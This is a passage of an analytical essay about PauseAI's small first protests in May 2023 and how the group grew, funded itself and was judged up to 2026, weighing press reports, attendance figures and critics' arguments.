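Politico's is the only known press report of the protest. PauseAI also lists a Euronews article as coverage, but that article, which Khatsenkova published three weeks later, on 14 June, does not mention the protest. She profiled the group and its founder, and described them as trying to lobby the EU into stopping the "roll-out" of more powerful systems. She also included the views of critics. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, had mocked the extinction statement of 30 May as technology leaders overpromising their product, and others thought that biased and incorrect answers were the more pressing problem.

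The protest may still have helped prompt the profile. The article's web address mistakenly calls PauseAI a "Brussels-based group", which would be an easier mistake to make if someone at Euronews knew of the group from the protest.

### The Commission meeting and the new members

PauseAI had also arranged to meet the European Commission on the day of the protest. The meeting was postponed, and WIRED later reported that it had taken place. The protest cannot have led to the meeting, because PauseAI had arranged it before the five protesters arrived. PauseAI may have chosen that day for the protest because some of its members had to be in Brussels anyway. The Commission meets many lobby groups, and there is no sign that this meeting changed its position on a pause or a summit.

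Twelve members of the European Parliament had already asked for a summit in April, so PauseAI did not bring that idea to Brussels either. In the same newsletter that reported the protest, Samoylov celebrated Rishi Sunak's promise to look into existential risk from AI. He congratulated the researcher David Krueger and the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the statement of 30 May. He did not connect the promise with PauseAI's protest, although he was an ally and had reason to be generous to the group.

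Membership grew from about 140 in Volpicelli's article to nearly 300 in Khatsenkova's. If both numbers refer to the Discord server, as they probably do, the group roughly doubled in three weeks. Some of the newcomers may have read about the protest in Politico. But the extinction statement, Altman's tour, the announcement of the British summit and further PauseAI protests in New York and London all came in the same three weeks, and any of them could also have led worried people to join.

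## How the protests were judged, from June 2023 to 2026

In June 2023 Morgan Meaker profiled PauseAI for WIRED. Fewer than ten people had come to each of the group's protests, with seven at the one in Parliament Square, London, on 8 June. Experts disagreed about whether the group's fears were justified. Meindertsma nevertheless felt there had been "a lot of progress".

He had some reason to think so. On 7 June, fifteen days after the Brussels protest, British prime minister Rishi Sunak had announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety, which PauseAI had been asking for.

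### Whether campaigning led to the British summit

By 7 June PauseAI had protested in London, San Francisco, Brussels and New York. Two people came to the London protest, the only one in Britain. The later protest in Parliament Square was better placed to reach British politicians, but it was held the day after the announcement.

Sunak had heard about the danger from people with much easier access to him. On 24 May, the day of the UCL protest, he met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and all three signed the extinction statement six days later. The FLI letter, Hinton's resignation and the European politicians' call for a summit had come earlier that spring. Sunak also wanted Britain to be the home of AI safety regulation, as he said in a speech the following week, and hosting the first summit was an obvious way to start.

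Showing that PauseAI contributed would require an official's testimony that Sunak's advisers had noticed the protests, or a government paper from before 7 June that mentioned them. No such evidence has come to light. It would also help to know when Sunak decided, because the protests could not have influenced him if he did so before 19 May. PauseAI has said that the announcement came "just 5 weeks" after its first protest, but that remark is only about timing.

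It is easier to defend the weaker claim that campaigners and worried scientists together had made extinction from AI something a prime minister could discuss in public. PauseAI was one of the campaigners, but in early June 2023 it was a very small part of that effort.

PauseAI protested outside the summit at Bletchley Park in November. Meindertsma saw the declaration that governments signed there as a small first step and still wanted binding treaties, which governments did not start negotiating at the summit.

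### The claim that Brussels came first

On its "About Us" page, PauseAI calls the protest outside Microsoft's Brussels office "our first public action". In April 2026, Fortune also named Brussels as the first protest. But PauseAI's early 2024 list of protests includes two before Brussels on 23 May 2023: one at DeepMind on 19 May and one at OpenAI in San Francisco on 20 May.

The list is almost certainly right about London, since the Camden New Journal's account fits the Friday session. Joseph Miller, who now directs PauseAI UK, also remembers London as the first protest. "The first ever protest was organised by Alistair. I showed up," he told Foot (2026) in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*. He may have meant the first in Britain, which is how Foot describes it.

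Any explanation of the discrepancy is conjecture. The "About Us" page is mainly about Meindertsma, and Brussels may have been the first protest he helped to run, whereas Stewart organised the one in London. PauseAI may also not yet have regarded the London volunteers as its own, but this is less convincing because the list marks two other protests, and not the DeepMind protest, as "not officially PauseAI". Press coverage may also have played a part, since anyone reconstructing the history from old articles would find Politico's report on Brussels more easily than a story in a London local paper. Fortune's wording is close to PauseAI's own, so it probably relied on PauseAI and does not count as independent confirmation.

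The dates suggest that volunteers in London and San Francisco were already acting on their own initiative in PauseAI's first weeks. The error of placing Brussels first matters a little because it implies that the group's founder started the protests and volunteers elsewhere followed.

### What PauseAI credits for its growth

PauseAI's leaders gave yet another account in mid-2026, starting with the Discord server through which the group recruited its first members and the weekly calls it held for them. Individual volunteers then started groups in their own countries by handing out flyers or contacting policymakers. Some of these groups became national chapters with their own weekly calls. The leaders called this early growth "a bit of a random walk", because a local group could collapse when one or two people got busy or moved away.

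They did not mention the protests of May 2023. This may be because they were asking for donations, and a protest by two people would do little to attract donors. The omission also fits their current view that protests work by showing politicians how many people care about AI risk and how serious they are. By that standard the first protests were counterproductive, since they showed that hardly anybody cared. If they helped, it must have been in some other way, such as by getting press coverage or finding people to organise the next one.

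By mid-2025 PauseAI had over 600 members and chapters in 13 countries. It had received money from FLI and was hiring for four paid positions.

### From two people to several hundred

Reporters often measure the movement's growth from 2023. Foot's September 2026 article contrasts the two men outside DeepMind with tens of thousands of new sign-ups. Infotechzy's *I checked out one of the biggest anti-AI protests ever*, a repost from MIT Technology Review, starts from the "two or three people" its author remembered outside Altman's talk. The main figures are:

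| Date | Place | People |
|---|---|---|
| 19 May 2023 | Google DeepMind, London | 2 |
| 23 May 2023 | Microsoft, Brussels | 5 |
| 8 June 2023 | Parliament Square, London | 7 |
| 30 June 2025 | Google DeepMind, London | a few dozen |
| February 2026 | European Parliament, Brussels | about 100 |
| 28 February 2026 | King's Cross, London | 300 to 500 |
| 21 November 2026 | BBC to Downing Street, London | hundreds, perhaps 1,000 |

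The later attendance figures are rough. PauseAI (2026) reported more than 300 people at the march through King's Cross. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* gives an estimated 300 at the peak, and 500 over the whole day according to Pull the Plug, which organised the march with PauseAI. These figures are compatible because the larger one includes people who came only to the discussion afterwards. Infotechzy reported "a couple hundred". A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) remembered marching with "thousands", which is almost certainly wrong.

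The November turnout is also uncertain. Mills (2026) gives about 1,000 in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, while Anadolu Agency reports "hundreds" in *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*.

In the article that Infotechzy reposted, Miller told MIT Technology Review that PauseAI appeared to be on "a somewhat exponential path". PauseAI UK estimates that its protests double in size about every seven months, but the rate depends heavily on the starting point. From two people outside DeepMind in May 2023 to 300 in February 2026, turnout doubled about every four and a half months. If there had been three people outside DeepMind, the figure would be five months. Starting from the seven people in Parliament Square gives six months. PauseAI UK thinks it and Pull the Plug brought roughly equal numbers to King's Cross, so from the same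 Parliament Square starting point, its own share of the crowd doubled every seven to eight months.

The table also makes the growth look smoother than it was, because it shows the first protests from 2023 and the biggest from later years. PauseAI lists four protests in London alone between 8 June and 18 July 2023, and in early 2024 the largest protest Meindertsma could recall had drawn maybe 20 people. Most of the growth came after the middle of 2025.

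### Why the growth does not credit the first protests

The protest movement may have grown for reasons unrelated to its first protests. AI systems became far more capable between 2023 and 2026, and PauseAI UK expects AI progress to be the main driver of its growth. Partners also brought their own supporters. Pull the Plug was a few months old in February 2026, and one of its two founders had co-founded the climate group Extinction Rebellion. Transformer's reporter met picture-book authors worried about their work and people worried about data centres. On 5 December 2026, Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion led hundreds of people from the BBC to Downing Street. Mills does not name PauseAI among the organisers.

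The surge in September 2026 has an even clearer cause. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI labs were gambling with people's lives. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, replied that Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet. *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that Hubinger also put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Perrigo (2026), in *The AI Tipping Point*, describes growing alarm inside the industry.

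PauseAI had put nearly the same number on a placard in Brussels three years earlier, to much less effect. Miller told Foot that "suddenly last week it has all completely changed". Louise Haigh, the deputy to Britain's prime minister, said that week that the government should "heed the warnings" of people at the forefront of developing AI. Protesters had been giving much the same warnings since 2023.

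One of the two people who protested outside DeepMind in London now runs the national chapter, but the five who protested in Brussels in 2023 left no lasting chapter. PauseAI Belgium began only in 2026, founded by people who had attended a PauseAI training conference in Brussels. About eighty people from fifteen countries came to that conference, so they probably made up a large part of the roughly 100 people PauseAI counted outside the European Parliament.

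This suggests that a small protest matters when someone stays to organise the next one, but two cities are too few to tell. London also has DeepMind's headquarters and hundreds of AI safety researchers, so a chapter would probably have appeared there anyway.

### The case that small protests do harm

Critics worry that small protests make AI safety look like a fringe cause. Researchers who brief ministers need politicians to take them seriously, and five people with placards could make that harder. The argument is plausible, and Politico's "rag-tag" is the kind of description these critics fear. Yet the British government announced its summit two weeks later, so the protests did not deter a prime minister from taking up the subject, at least in 2023.

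Protests also tend to change a campaign's message. In *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*, a sympathetic attendee of the February 2026 march liked the chants about not wanting to die but thought the event was mostly about hostility to billionaire technology bosses. The attendee would probably not go again if PauseAI organised the protest with a group the attendee disliked. PauseAI had more control over its message in 2023, when everybody at a protest could agree on the slogans beforehand. A coalition brings a bigger crowd, which may want something other than a pause.

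The most serious accusation concerns violence. In April 2026 somebody tried to firebomb Sam Altman's house in San Francisco, and the suspect had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's Discord server. PauseAI condemned the attack and said none of the messages explicitly called for violence. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher and critic of the movement, told Fortune that apocalyptic talk can radicalise "young, anxious followers" even when nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano of the University of Bath, who studies anti-technology extremism, replied that people too easily confuse groups that want regulation with groups that want to destroy technology. He thought ignoring people's fears could push some of them towards extremes.

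Weiss-Blatt objects to the message that extinction is near, which people can also find in books and podcasts. The objection applies to protests only insofar as they spread that message. The suspect joined the server about a year after the first protests, and nothing connects him to them. A protest might even reduce the danger by giving frightened people something lawful to do, as Meindertsma had hoped in 2023. But lawful protest may not satisfy everyone. The two founders of Stop AI, a group that blocked OpenAI's offices, had both been involved in PauseAI before PauseAI US expelled them for wanting to break the law.

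PauseAI has since also fallen out with PauseAI US, partly over tone. According to a reader's comment on *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, argues for angry confrontation on the grounds that polite criticism is too easy to ignore in an emergency and that public accusations bring in donations and recruits. The reader objects that bringing in recruits is different from changing what the wider public thinks, and that harsh moral condemnation does not seem to have worked well for animal rights. Stewart's stall with brownies was very far from this approach, so any harm that confrontation does is little evidence about the effect of the protest at DeepMind.

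### The case that they recruit people and open debate

Miller's case is the best evidence that a small protest can recruit people. He was an engineer who joined Stewart in protest in 2023, and by 2026 he was co-organising the march through King's Cross. He was already worried about AI, so the protest did not change his mind. It may have led him to become an organiser, although he might have become one without it.

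The sociologist Doug McAdam found a similar pattern in 1986 when he studied Freedom Summer, a dangerous campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi in 1964. All the applicants believed in the cause. The main differences were that those who went were more likely than those who withdrew to know other participants and to have organised before. A protest creates these ties and gives people this experience, so it may affect the protesters more than the passers-by. Protesters also bring friends. One man at the King's Cross march, who worked in finance, came with his roommate, partly because he had little else to do on a Saturday. Someone without a friend in the movement would have been much less likely to join two strangers outside DeepMind.

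Training may work better than protest alone. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* describes an attendee who left a PauseAI conference more supportive of the group after finding its strategy more reasonable than expected. But the conference combined a protest with lobbying training and meetings with politicians, so the change is hard to attribute to the protest. And Laiba Rehman, a student who helped organise an emergency protest after Coxon's resignation, came to the cause by reading about AI while studying how to extend human life, according to Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*. She has paused her degree and cries about extinction a few times a week, much as Meindertsma did in 2023.

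Small protests can also make specific demands that a company can meet. In June 2025, a few dozen people gathered outside DeepMind because Google had released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety report it had promised. In *The Google DeepMind Protest*, PauseAI asks the company to say when it would publish such reports and which outside testers it had used. In August, more than 60 British politicians signed a letter from PauseAI about the same promises. A couple of months later, Google gave Britain's AI Security Institute access to its next model, Gemini 3 Pro, before releasing it. PauseAI UK thinks the letter helped. It may have, but Google has not said so, and the protest, if it helped at all, would have helped less than the letter.

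The 2026 march made a less practical demand, that the heads of the AI companies publicly back a pause. But PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told MIT Technology Review at the march, "I don't think that the pressure on companies will ever work." He hoped instead to make AI a less attractive career and to protect whistleblowers. The demand may have been meant more for the public than for the companies.

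Charlie Harrison has looked for lessons for AI in Europe's protests against genetically modified crops. They are an encouraging precedent, because the EU approved no new GM crops between late 1998 and 2004, despite strong commercial pressure. However, Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth were already large organisations, and the scandal over mad cow disease had recently destroyed much of the public's trust in food regulators. Shoppers could also refuse to buy GM food, which gave supermarkets a reason to drop it. The case is therefore better evidence of what a mass movement can do after a scandal than of what seven people in a square can do. More fundamentally, Europe could keep GM crops out of its fields whatever American farmers planted, but refusing to build a superintelligence would not protect it from one built elsewhere.

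There is little research on the AI protests themselves. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat, according to Transformer. This could help PauseAI choose its slogans, but it does not show whether a protest changes anyone's mind. To test that, researchers would need to survey people before and after a protest and compare them with similar people who had not heard of it. The 2023 protests had two to seven protesters and little coverage, so any effect on national opinion would have been far too small to detect.

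### PauseAI's finances after October 2026

PauseAI's leaders warned in mid-2026 that their money would run out in October. They had spent less than $600,000 in three years and needed about $300,000 a year just to keep going. PauseAI UK, which costs about £100,000 a year, had funding from the global group only until the end of June, and an appeal had brought in about £5,000.

It is not known whether either organisation has closed the gap. PauseAI still organised the march to Downing Street in November, three weeks after the month in which it had expected to run out of money. The surge of supporters in September may have brought donations, but that is a guess. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, published on 25 November, Gates (2026) still considered grassroots groups very underfunded compared with the rest of the AI safety field. Gates used to run such a group and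 might be expected to think so. But PauseAI's problem had clearly changed since 2023, when it could not get ten people to a protest. Its leaders now said that newcomers were arriving faster than they could take them in.
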